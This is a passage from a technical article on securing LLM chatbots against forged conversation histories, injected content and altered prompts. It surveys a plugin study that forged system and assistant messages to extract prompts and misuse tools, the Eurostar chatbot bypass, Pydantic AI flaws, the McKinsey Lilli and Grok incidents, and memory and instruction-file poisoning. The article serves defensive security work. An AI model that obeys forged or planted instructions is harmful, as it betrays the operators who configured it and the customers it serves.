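A history can also contain tool calls. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns that in the library's Python version, a tool call at the end of a supplied history runs immediately, before the model has processed anything, so whoever wrote the history chooses the tool and its inputs. Pydantic AI drops unfinished tool calls from a browser's history by default, but Pydantic says that a client able to submit a history can always fabricate one. The remedy is to stop relying on the browser's copy or to make changes to it detectable.

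### Keeping the history on the server or with the provider

In 2025, Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* recommended either signing histories or keeping them on the server.

The simplest choice is to keep the earlier messages on the server, as `handle_chat` does. In Pydantic AI, the developer sets the history option to `server` and saves each finished conversation. The library then takes the earlier messages from the store and ignores everything in the browser's list up to and including the chatbot's last answer, so the chat page can keep sending the full list. The library accepts a tool result in the new part of the list only if it answers a tool call that is still open in the stored history.

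Customers may also expect to edit an earlier question or ask for a new answer. To allow this, Pydantic AI cuts the stored history just before the question and continues from there. The shop therefore deliberately gives customers limited write access, letting them delete their own later messages and the replies to them. A customer could use this to remove abusive messages before a moderator sees them. Pydantic suggests keeping the replaced messages in a separate record if the shop needs them.

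The conversation on the page can also differ from the one in the store. If the model fails halfway through an answer, the page may show half a reply that the server never saved. If a customer asks questions in two tabs at once, the server may try to add both answers to the same history. Pydantic AI's conversation store saves the answer that finishes first and signals the other tab to reload.

Alternatively, the company that runs the model can store the conversation history. OpenAI lets an application create a conversation on OpenAI's servers and then send only that conversation's identifier with each new message. An application can also name the previous response and continue from it.

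The shop still needs a record of which customer owns which identifier. The application uses the shop's own credentials to reach the stored conversation, so if it accepts an identifier from the browser without checking who owns it, a customer who obtains another customer's identifier can continue that person's conversation. Pydantic's *Messages and chat history* states that an identifier from a client does not prove ownership. The shop should look up the provider's identifier in its own database instead of asking the browser for it.

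A history stored with OpenAI can also be false. When an application creates a conversation, it can supply up to 20 initial items with their roles. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* states that messages with the assistant role are "presumed to have been generated by the model". If the shop's server copies those items from the browser, OpenAI will store a forged history and use it in every later request.

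### Signing a history the browser keeps

The browser can hold the history safely if the server can detect changes to it. To detect them, the server uses a secret key and HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code called a tag. The same key and text always produce the same tag, and nobody without the key can work out the right tag for a new text. Programmers often call this signing, although cryptographers use that word only for a related technique with two keys.

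Each message's tag should cover the conversation, the message's position, its role, its content and the tag of the message before it:

```text
tag(0) = HMAC(key, conversation)
tag(n) = HMAC(key, [conversation, n, role(n), content(n), tag(n−1)])
```

Suppose the conversation so far has four messages:

| n | Role | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | user | When will my order arrive? |
| 2 | assistant | It should arrive on Thursday. |
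| 3 | user | Can I return a kettle I have used? |
| 4 | assistant | No, only an unused one. |

With the next question, the browser returns these four messages and tag 4. The server starts from tag 0, recalculates the tags in order and compares its tag 4 with the browser's. If the customer has changed message 2 into a promise of a refund, the server gets a different tag 2, which changes tags 3 and 4 as well. The two versions of tag 4 then don't match, so the server rejects the history.

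Covering the role in the tag stops a customer from relabelling their own question as the chatbot's answer. Covering the conversation also stops them from passing off another conversation's history as this one's. If the server doesn't record who owns each conversation, the tag should cover the customer's account too. The position is a second check on the order of messages, which the chain of tags already protects.

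The previous tag matters because a customer can collect several genuine versions of a conversation. If the server signed each message without the previous tag, a customer could go back, change message 3 to "Can I return an unused kettle?" and receive the answer "Yes, within 30 days." They could then put that answer after the original message 3, which asked about a used kettle, so that the chatbot appears to accept used kettles. The server wouldn't notice, because both messages are genuine and in their proper positions. With the previous tag included, message 4's tag also depends on the question it answered, so the server detects the swap.

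Signing only the last message is weaker still. If the tag covers only message 4, the customer can rewrite the first three, and the server will still find a valid tag and pass the whole list to the model. TechRadar reported in *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* that security testers found a weakness of this kind in the train operator's chatbot, which properly checked only the latest messages. A server can safely check a single tag only if that tag depends on every earlier message.

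Even a complete chain does not stop a customer from going back to an earlier point in the conversation. Suppose the chatbot alerts the staff and confirms this in message 8. The customer then sends back only the first four messages with tag 4. The tag is valid because the server issued it, and nothing in those messages shows that the conversation continued. The chatbot may alert the staff again each time the customer does this. An attacker can also try different wordings from the same point without the failed attempts appearing in the history.

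This is a replay, and checking the tag alone can't prevent it, because the old history's tag is still valid. The server has to remember the latest tag for each conversation and reject a history that ends in any other. It must also replace the stored tag as soon as it accepts a request, or a customer could send the same history twice at once. An expiry time inside the tag limits how old a replayed history can be, but the history can still be replayed until it expires.

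The server now stores something for every conversation, which signatures were supposed to avoid. Pydantic gives a related reason for not signing histories in its library. It says that a signature is useful only if the server kept a record of the run, and a server with that record doesn't need the client's copy. This argument is persuasive for most operators, since text is cheap to store. The exception is an operator that prefers not to keep its customers' words. It can prevent replays while storing very little, because a common form of HMAC produces 32-byte tags.

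### What model providers refuse to accept

Anthropic already runs a check of this kind on part of the history. Its Claude models reason before they answer, and the application receives that reasoning in encrypted thinking blocks, which it sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, with newer models the server accepts a block only if the system prompt, tools and messages that came before it are unchanged. Otherwise, it returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and continues.

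Anthropic introduced the check to protect itself, because people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts from 31 August 2026 onwards.

A shop can't rely on the check to stop customers from forging the conversation history. According to the error message in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the developer should remove the thinking block or have the server drop it. A customer who controls the history could likewise leave out the thinking blocks and send altered messages. Anthropic also accepts turns that another company's model wrote, so it does not require every assistant message to come from Claude.

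Anthropic's guide says that a request to Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if it supplies the opening words of the model's next reply. This closes one way to steer the model, but developers who relied on such openings to set the data format must now ask for that format in the system prompt. The restriction covers only the next reply, so the application still has to protect earlier replies in the conversation.

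OpenAI offered something closer to a prepared statement. A developer could store a prompt with OpenAI, and the application would send its identifier, a version number and values for its variables. In 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the feature on 30 November. It now advises developers to keep each prompt in their own code, as a function that takes the variable values and returns the list of messages. In its example, the fixed instructions go into a system message, and the customer's name and problem go into a user message.

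Stored prompts kept the wording out of the browser, but they didn't give the model a separate channel for the values. A function on the shop's server can enforce the same separation of template and values. OpenAI also recommends reviewing prompt changes together with the product code they affect, so the shop can catch a function that puts a customer's name in the system message before customers use it.

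### What the protection costs

Each place to keep the history has its own costs:

| Where the history is | Storage | Privacy | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's server | The whole conversation, which the server loads for each question | The shop must protect and eventually delete what customers wrote | Customers can change devices, and the shop can change providers |
| The model provider | An identifier and its owner | The provider keeps the conversation | Moving to another provider means exporting the history |
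| The browser, with signatures | The latest tag, if the shop wants to prevent replays | The shop can avoid keeping the text, but the customer can read all of it | The history stays on one device unless the customer copies it |

Storage costs little. Twenty messages of 500 characters take up about 10 kilobytes, so a million such conversations fit into 10 gigabytes. Saving the search passages too could multiply that several times. If the provider keeps the history, the shop doesn't have to resend old messages, but it still pays for them. OpenAI charges for all the earlier tokens each time the model processes them.

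Privacy is harder to settle, because every design sends the text of the conversation to the model provider. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default. Developers can turn this off, but the 30-day limit does not cover messages in OpenAI's stored conversations. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5.2 unless it has expressly agreed otherwise. If a shop leaves the history in the browser to avoid keeping personal data, its provider may still keep that data.

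Signatures detect changes to the history but don't hide its contents. If the history includes staff notes from the search, the customer can read them in the browser. Pydantic AI can send the page a placeholder instead of a tool's result. But if the browser keeps the history, it later sends back the placeholder, and the model no longer has the real result. Pydantic therefore recommends keeping the history on the server whenever an application hides results from its users.

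Users also lose the ability to correct one of the chatbot's answers and continue from the corrected version, or to import a conversation from another assistant with its roles intact. The server can accept an outside conversation as quoted text inside a user message, so that the model can refer to it without treating the assistant messages in it as its own. An application for prompt developers, who need to write every part of a prompt, should openly let them do so and treat everything they submit as written by them. It must then check separately that each user has permission for whatever its tools can do.

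## What happens when users can write parts they should not?

The owner of a small shop is more likely to install a plugin, a ready-made add-on for the website, than to write a function like `handle_chat`. In that case, the plugin's maker decides what the browser may send. In a study published in November 2025, Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins and found that eight accepted the conversation history from the browser without checking it.

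### Eight plugins that trusted the browser

The team searched a public archive of web pages from August 2024 for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 websites that used the plugins, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. The team visited 200 of these sites and got answers from the chatbots on 125. Some of the chatbots that didn't answer had used up their OpenAI quota. By April 2025, the archive contained 17,474 sites with the plugins.

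The team then installed each plugin on a test site and watched its traffic. Three plugins hold a connection open for the whole conversation, which preserves the history. The other 14 send each question as a separate request. Six of these store the history on a server or with the model provider, and the remaining eight have the browser send it with every request.

About 8,000 of the websites used one of those eight plugins. Anyone who could edit a browser's request could rewrite the chatbot's earlier answers or invent new ones. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged messages under the system role. The model received these messages as additional developer instructions, alongside the owner's system prompt.

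A site owner would have had trouble noticing forged messages. The plugins' dashboards, where owners read past conversations, showed the chatbot's original greeting even if an attacker had replaced it, and left out system messages. With three of the plugins, the owner could have found the forgeries in OpenAI's logs. The unchecked history went unnoticed for nearly two years, even though security researchers had found other flaws in some of the plugins. Two of the eight each had more than ten entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, for older problems such as SQL injection.

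### A test on 300 live sites

Kaya and colleagues tested forged messages on 300 randomly chosen sites, all using the most popular plugin, to try to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. A plain request from the user succeeded on 1% of the sites. A forged system message that told the chatbot to comply raised this to 56%, and a forged assistant message raised it to 55%. In total, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed their prompts.

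The team couldn't see the real prompts, so it counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. Most of these sentences were probably genuine, though a model could have made them up. Three-quarters of the extracted prompts largely matched a known template, and 31% were exact copies.

The rise from 1% to 56% probably overstates the effect of the role, because the forged messages also included a pretext for revealing the prompt, while the plain request only asked for it.

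The prompts contained few secrets, since most were minor variations on public templates. But in about 97% of them, the owner told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its job, and a forged message can undermine that instruction.

### The same words under different roles

To separate the effect of the role from that of the wording, Kaya and colleagues built their own chatbot, a sales agent for a brand of water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave the attacker three goals:

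- Reveal the system prompt.
- Write computer code, which stands for any work that the shop doesn't want to pay for. Criminals already resell access to language models that they have hijacked.
- Misuse a notification tool, so that it sends a link of the attacker's choice to a channel that the whole staff can read.

They also tried three system prompts based on those they had found on real sites. The loose one gave the chatbot its job but set no strict limits. The hardened one forbade tasks unrelated to the job. The third added an explicit ban on programming to the hardened one. The attacker's instructions arrived either in a forged message followed by an ordinary question, or in the same user message as the question. The team ran every combination ten times.

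Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message, at the start, so a plugin that forwards a second one usually gets an error. Therefore, only the results from the five OpenAI models can show how much the system role adds. The table gives these results, with each figure based on 50 runs.

| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message | Forged assistant message | User message |
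|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Loose | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| | Hardened | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Write code | Loose | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| | Hardened | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the tool | Loose | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| | Hardened | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| | Hardened, programming forbidden | 60% | 36% | 2% |

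Attacks sent in the user role almost never worked on these models. The 12% in the top row came entirely from GPT-4.1 mini, which revealed the loose prompt in six runs out of ten. Forged system messages succeeded far more often in every row, and the success rate for forged assistant messages usually fell between the two. Forged assistant messages often influenced the reply even though assistant messages carry no authority.

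A stricter system prompt helped against requests for code, especially when it explicitly mentioned programming. It did not protect the notification tool. The attack on the tool succeeded more often as the prompt became stricter, but this rise may mean little because one model's behaviour can move these averages by 20 percentage points.

Kaya and colleagues conclude that developers need to strengthen the tool's own instructions separately. They had a language model add rules to those instructions, such as one to use only the channel the owner had chosen, and attack success fell by 40% to 75%. They did not test the new rules against an attacker who had adapted to them.

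Removing write access helped much less on some other models. Google's three Gemini models misused the notification tool in every run when the attack came in an ordinary user message, whichever system prompt they had, so a forged assistant message could not raise the rate. With the loose system prompt, they revealed that prompt more often in response to a user message (83%) than to a forged assistant message (60%). With the hardened prompts, however, user messages extracted the system prompt at most 3% of the time, while forged assistant messages did so at least 97% of the time.

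Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku misused the tool in every run where the attack came from the user role. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in those runs, but always did after a forged assistant message. A shop using Sonnet 4 would have gained a great deal from keeping the history on its server, but one using Haiku or Gemini would also have needed ordinary code in the tool to refuse any channel except the right one.

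All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages may not hold for the models that shops use now. The attacks were also fairly simple. The team wrote five versions of each and kept the one that worked best in trials. They did not use the automated searches that broke StruQ and SecAlign, so a determined attacker might have done better against the same models.

The advantage of the system role will probably persist even if the exact figures change, because it comes from the providers' training. Kaya and colleagues point out that a forged system message differs from a user's attempt to override the system prompt by only one token, the role name, and that training on the instruction hierarchy did not cover messages with that difference.

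### Reviews with the owner's authority

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can also expose the chatbot to outsiders' text by automatically collecting a website's content. A program visits the pages, strips out the layout and keeps the visible text, which on a product page includes customer reviews. Many plugins repeat the collection at intervals to keep the chatbot up to date, so a malicious review can enter its knowledge base and stay there.

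Without posting anything, Kaya and colleagues checked how many real shops were open to this. They randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The team asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about existing reviews, for instance why a named customer had complained, and 13 replied with details from the reviews.

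More than 13 shops were probably exposed, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. But the test showed only that reviews reached the chatbots. Whether a malicious review would have changed their behaviour depends on the model, the system prompt and where the plugin puts the text.

Only one plugin put retrieved text under the tool role, where such text belongs. Seven put it under the system role, four under the assistant role and three under the user role. The team could read the roles in OpenAI's logs for some plugins, but for most of the commercial ones it had to infer them by questioning the chatbot. In the seven plugins that use the system role, a stranger's review reaches the model labelled as the shop owner's instructions, without the stranger having to forge anything.

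The team tested the effect on its water-bottle chatbot. A malicious review contained an instruction to search the web for a rival brand, and an innocent customer then asked the chatbot about the product. The team counted the attack as successful if the chatbot ran that search and gave the customer links from the results.

When the program added the review to the end of the system prompt, as some of the plugins do, the attack succeeded in 32% to 41% of runs across the 11 models, depending on the system prompt. When the review arrived under the tool role, the attack succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs. Putting tags around the retrieved text reduced the success rate in most settings for OpenAI's models but did not consistently help with Google's.

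Mislabelling the review as part of the system prompt affected some of the more capable models most. With the loose system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction in the review in nine runs out of ten when the review was part of the system prompt, and in one out of ten when it came under the tool role. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku never followed it in either place. Kaya and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains, including a sentence added by a stranger.

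Even the right label lets some attacks through, so a shop may prefer to keep reviews out of the knowledge base. The team wrote a program, UGCBuster, that groups a page's text by its position in the page's code and asks a language model which groups look like visitors' contributions. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged one other. It cost about five US cents per page. However, if a shop excludes reviews, its chatbot can no longer tell customers what other buyers thought of a product.

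### What the plugin makers fixed

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the unchecked histories to the makers of all eight plugins. Four makers replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server and adopted stricter system prompts that forbid programming. About half of the 8,000 affected websites used that plugin, so one company's changes removed much of the problem.

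The second most popular plugin, which about 3,400 websites used in April 2025, remained vulnerable. Its maker said some customers' workflows depend on being able to modify messages, and added only a log warning when the plugin detects a forgery. The other makers had either not replied or not acted by the time the study appeared. The team also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from reviews, but neither did anything to reduce it.

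The chatbots were also gaining more power. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the team had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Forty-two had tools that the site owners had added themselves. The team could not inspect how these worked, but leaked descriptions suggested that some could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. A forged history may cost the owner little more than the price of the replies if the chatbot can only talk, but it also puts customers at risk if the chatbot has access to orders or passwords.

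### Eurostar's chatbot and its critics

Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, had a chatbot that could reply to users but not take actions. Its developers had taken more precautions than the plugin makers, including a filter for unwanted messages and a system of signatures. Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, still got past the filter by changing the chat history. The firm published his findings on 22 December 2025.

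*Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's account of the fault. The browser sent the whole conversation with every question, and a signature could show that a message had passed the filter, but the server checked only the latest message's signature. Donald could make that message harmless and change the earlier ones, which went "straight into the model as trusted context". He used this to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

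Donald also found that the page displayed the chatbot's replies without sanitising them. The system prompt included an instruction to format answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that they could contain links. Once Donald could steer the model, he could make it return HTML of his choice, including an unauthorised script that ran in the chat window, which is known as cross-site scripting. Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) notes that the script ran only in the browser of the person who had triggered it.

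The server also accepted any text as a conversation or message identifier. Donald thought an attacker might use this to make another customer's browser load the attacker's conversation and run the script. He did not try this, and he reported no access to anyone else's data.

Eurostar told the newspaper City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and got no answer for weeks, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. When Pen Test Partners persisted, Eurostar suggested that the firm was attempting blackmail, which Donald denied. Eurostar later corrected the flaws, but Donald was still unsure whether it had fixed every one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025).

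Critics thought the report overstated these problems. The most detailed reply came from mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language-model applications against attacks. mldangelo argued that a vulnerability generally involves crossing a security boundary and demonstrable harm, and that Donald had shown neither. Getting past a public help chatbot's filter only lets a user steer the model with different text. The system prompt need not be secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. Companies that pay for reports of security flaws also commonly exclude scripts that affect only the person who runs them. On this view, the uncleaned HTML is a real but minor bug. Donald had also written that the issues "weren't desperately serious".

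mldangelo is right about the harm. Donald showed that he could make the chatbot say things to him, but not that he could do anything to another customer. But Eurostar had built the filter to control what reached the model, and anyone willing to edit a request could get around it. Both sides agree that the same weakness would matter more if the chatbot could act or read private data. If an operator added bookings to such a chatbot without revisiting how it handles the chat history, a minor flaw would become a serious one. The plugin study shows how quickly owners add tools.

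### Flaws in the cleaning of a forged history

Pydantic AI accepts earlier messages from the browser by default and cleans them before use. Security notices published in 2026 describe three ways an attacker could still use those messages to cause harm without having to manipulate the model.

One flaw involved messages in the history that point to a file on the web, which the library may download for the model to use. OSV's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes how a history from an untrusted source could exploit this. The flaw is a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send a request to an address they choose. That address may be inside the company's own network, where the outsider could not reach it directly. OSV rates the flaw's severity as 8.6 out of 10. Version 1.56.0 of the library fixed it.

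A message can also refer to a file by an identifier instead of a web address if the file is already in the application's cloud storage or its account with the model provider. The library checked web addresses against an allowlist but passed these identifiers on unchecked, according to *CVE-2026-54249 Detail*, a record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The provider then fetched the file using the application's credentials, so a customer who supplied the identifier of somebody else's file could make the server read it.

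This is another confused deputy problem, but this time the server and the provider misused their privileges, and the model only received the file. Training a model to distrust outside instructions would not have prevented it. The attacker needed a valid identifier, and how hard it was to guess depended on how the application named its files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026) rates the severity at 6.8.

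The last flaw was in the cleaning itself. The library removes unanswered tool calls from the message history a browser sends, because it would run one left at the end. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, the library chose which message to inspect before it had finished cleaning the others. If cleaning emptied the last message, the library dropped it, and the message before it became the last. The library never inspected that message, so it ran any unanswered tool call there.

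The library would drop a forged system message, for example, so the rule that protected the system prompt could undermine the rule that protected the tools, although each worked properly alone. StruQ's filter repeats its deletions to avoid a similar problem. Pydantic AI's cleaning needed to check for unanswered tool calls in the history that remained after every deletion.

An attacker who exploited this chose both the tool and its inputs. The call ran without the model taking a turn, so it also skipped any check the developer had attached to the model's turns. Tools that required a person's approval did not run automatically, so the possible damage depended on what the other tools could do. OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) gives a severity of 6.5.

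Versions 1.107.1 and 2.5.0 fixed the tool-call flaw. Version 1.106.0, released slightly earlier, had fixed the file-identifier flaw, but developers who stopped at that version were still exposed to forged tool calls.

For the file flaw, OSV advised developers who could not update to stop passing the browser's history to the model, or to remove the file references first. The shop's `handle_chat` already follows the first, stricter option. If the shop later lets customers attach a photograph of a broken kettle, the browser must also send a file identifier. The server should then check who uploaded that file before passing it to the model.

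## Who else can change the stored instructions?

`handle_chat` loads version 12 of the support template from a prompt store, which is the database, repository or service that holds an application's templates and system prompts. Customers can't reach the store through the chat page, but the shop's developers can edit it and the server has a password for it. If a flaw elsewhere on the website lets an outsider use that password, the outsider may be able to rewrite the system prompt. A rewritten system prompt affects every customer, whereas a forged history affects only the conversation that contains it. `handle_chat` also gives the rewritten prompt the developer's full authority.

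### A flaw in McKinsey's chatbot

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal chatbot called Lilli, which its staff of more than 40,000 use to search the firm's research and analyse documents. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how an AI agent got into Lilli's database on 28 February 2026. CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, gave the agent no password. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's server accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

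Lilli's developers had parameterised the values in each search, so nobody could inject SQL through them. But each value in a request also has a field name, and the server copied the field names straight into the SQL command. If the shop made the same mistake, its code might look like this:

```python
columns = ", ".join(request.json.keys())
sql = f"INSERT INTO searches ({columns}) VALUES (?, ?)"
```

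The question marks protect the two values, but the column names come from the browser, so anyone who edits the request can use them to add to the command.

Adding another `?` placeholder would not fix this, because databases accept parameters only for values, not column names. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends taking column names from the application's own code or checking them against an allowlist. `handle_chat` already uses an allowlist, since `parse` rejects any field outside its list of three.

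CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that the attack took two hours and cost $20 in tokens. He also said McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

### What CodeWall showed and what it inferred

CodeWall says its agent gained full read and write access to the database, which also held Lilli's system prompts. It concludes that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command. It does not say that its agent rewrote any, and the consequences it lists, such as subtly altered financial models, are hypothetical.

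The evidence for write access is weak. CodeWall published neither its requests nor a record of any change it made. A flaw in a command that saves searches does not always let an attacker alter a different table, because that depends on the database software and the account's permissions. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had corrected the article before publication, which would make a serious error less likely, but McKinsey has not publicly confirmed this.

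Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. For example, CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million chat messages might be a count of database rows, not of messages the agent retrieved. CodeWall also listed 728,000 files, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times, in *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, that the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk". The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that CodeWall also had a commercial interest in the story.

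Later accounts claimed more than CodeWall reported. CodeWall counted "95 configs across 12 model types", which included system prompts and model settings, and listed them among the things its agent found beyond the database. A week later, Traefik's *The McKinsey Breach Was SQL Injection* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security software, described them as 95 writable system prompts. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) placed all 95 prompts in the compromised database. Neither offers new evidence, so the number of prompts an attacker could have changed remains unknown.

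McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says the firm fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement does not mention the system prompts.

In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, Promptfoo co-founder Michael D'Angelo argues that this was an ordinary application flaw that happened to reach an AI system, and Kiledjian agrees. They are right about the cause. No defence against prompt injection would have helped, because a model that follows a rewritten system prompt is doing what it was trained to do. Both also accept that keeping prompts in a writable database makes such a flaw more serious, since anyone who can change a row can change the chatbot's behaviour without releasing new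 code.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

An insider may be able to change the instructions without exploiting a flaw. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that the person had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person, publish the added text or explain how the change got through.

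xAI had blamed an employee for a similar change in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder said that an employee had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt.

After the May incident, xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change
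- add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Only the added checks could have prevented the change. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, but only if the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a system prompt containing a sentence that Willison found nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

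### Memories and instruction files

Some parts of a prompt are meant to change without a developer's involvement. Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Coding agents, which use a model to write and run software, read instruction files from the project's folder. An attacker who gets a false entry into a memory or instruction file can influence every later session that loads it. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes how an attacker can write the entry directly, hide it in a file that the user submits, or plant it in outside content that the agent reads and saves.

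Companies already try to change what AI assistants remember in order to promote themselves. In 2026, Microsoft reported that its researchers had found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies, in 60 days of links in email traffic. The links typically sit behind a button for summarising a web page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

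Server-side prompt construction can't prevent this, because the message arrives from the user's account and the server correctly gives it the user role, even though a marketer wrote it. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making such links are available online.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories about a user, which influence later conversations when they become relevant. Warning the models in the prompt did not consistently help.

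*MemoryDojo* (2026) tested memory systems already filled with ordinary conversations and found that poisoning them with false entries still worked, but less well than with an empty memory, because the false entries had to compete with genuine ones for retrieval. Tests on an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to long-standing users. In three of the systems, poisoning also made the assistant worse at recalling genuine conversations.

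Instruction files often carry more authority than memories. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that Cline and Gemini CLI can write instructions that later sessions load into the system prompt. Other agents only read instructions that people wrote. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's server, adds several such files to the prompt on every turn and can modify its own configuration. Text that enters one session under the tool role, with no authority, could therefore become part of the system prompt in the next.

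In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They created files for a fictional software engineer, planted malicious instructions in some of them, and gave the agents ordinary tasks. The planted instructions could affect both the current session and later ones, though success varied widely with the model and the attacker's goal. One goal was to have the agent make every new program display the user's private login key.

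Getting the text into the files was harder. Gadgil and colleagues showed the agents malicious outside content, but the agents rarely overwrote their instruction files. The researchers suspect the agents treat these files as more privileged than other text, which may explain why chat assistants saved false memories more readily. But they tried these attacks only in early exploration, so their evidence that the agents resist them is weaker than their evidence that planted text can do harm.

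Attackers can also change the stored instructions without persuading the model. Users copy instruction files from public repositories, including anything hidden in the files. They also install skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a skill can write to an instruction file, that the agent can't tell the skill's entries from the user's, and that these entries remain after the user removes the skill.

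Someone who can only create new files can sometimes still remove instructions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default reads a project's `AGENTS.md` file only if it finds no instruction file of its own. If someone adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` file, Claude Code silently stops reading `AGENTS.md`. An attacker could disable a project's rules this way without editing them, and a developer could do it by accident while saving a private preference.

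### Protecting the prompt store

An operator can combine several controls. The table shows the likely effect of each on the cases above. The Grok column is less certain because xAI's explanation was brief.

| Control | Rewriting Lilli's prompts through the search flaw | The change to Grok's prompt | Poisoned memories and instruction files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only database account | Prevents it | No effect if the employee had separate write access | Can protect fixed instructions, but an assistant has to write memories |
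| Separate store | Prevents it if the flaw gives no access to that store | No effect on an employee with access | Keeps the developer's rules apart from what the model writes |
| Enforced review | No effect, because the injection bypasses the review | Prevents it if the reviewer objects | Stops entries that a reviewer recognises as false |
| Hash or signature | Keeps the altered prompt out of use | Prevents it if the employee can't approve a new hash or sign alone | Suits fixed files, but not memories that change often |
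| Audit log | Shows whether anyone changed a prompt | Identifies the account that made the change | Helps find and delete false entries |
| Alert on change | Shortens the attack | Shortens the incident | Lets the user notice an unexpected memory |

A program connects to a database through an account, and the database can limit what each account may do. The shop could use these permissions:

```sql
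GRANT SELECT ON prompts TO chat_server;
GRANT SELECT, INSERT ON conversations TO chat_server;
GRANT INSERT ON searches TO search_server;
```

`SELECT` lets an account read a table, and `INSERT` lets it add rows. The chat server can load prompts but can't change them, and the search server can't read or change them. An attacker who found a flaw like Lilli's in the shop's search could save false searches but not reach the prompts or customers' conversations. OWASP likewise recommends a separate account for each application, with access only to the tables it needs. The accounts must not own the tables, because an owner can usually give itself more permissions.

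The shop could also keep its prompts outside the database, for example in its code repository, and release them with the rest of the program. An attacker who took over the database would then find no prompts to change. This works only if the database password doesn't also open the repository.

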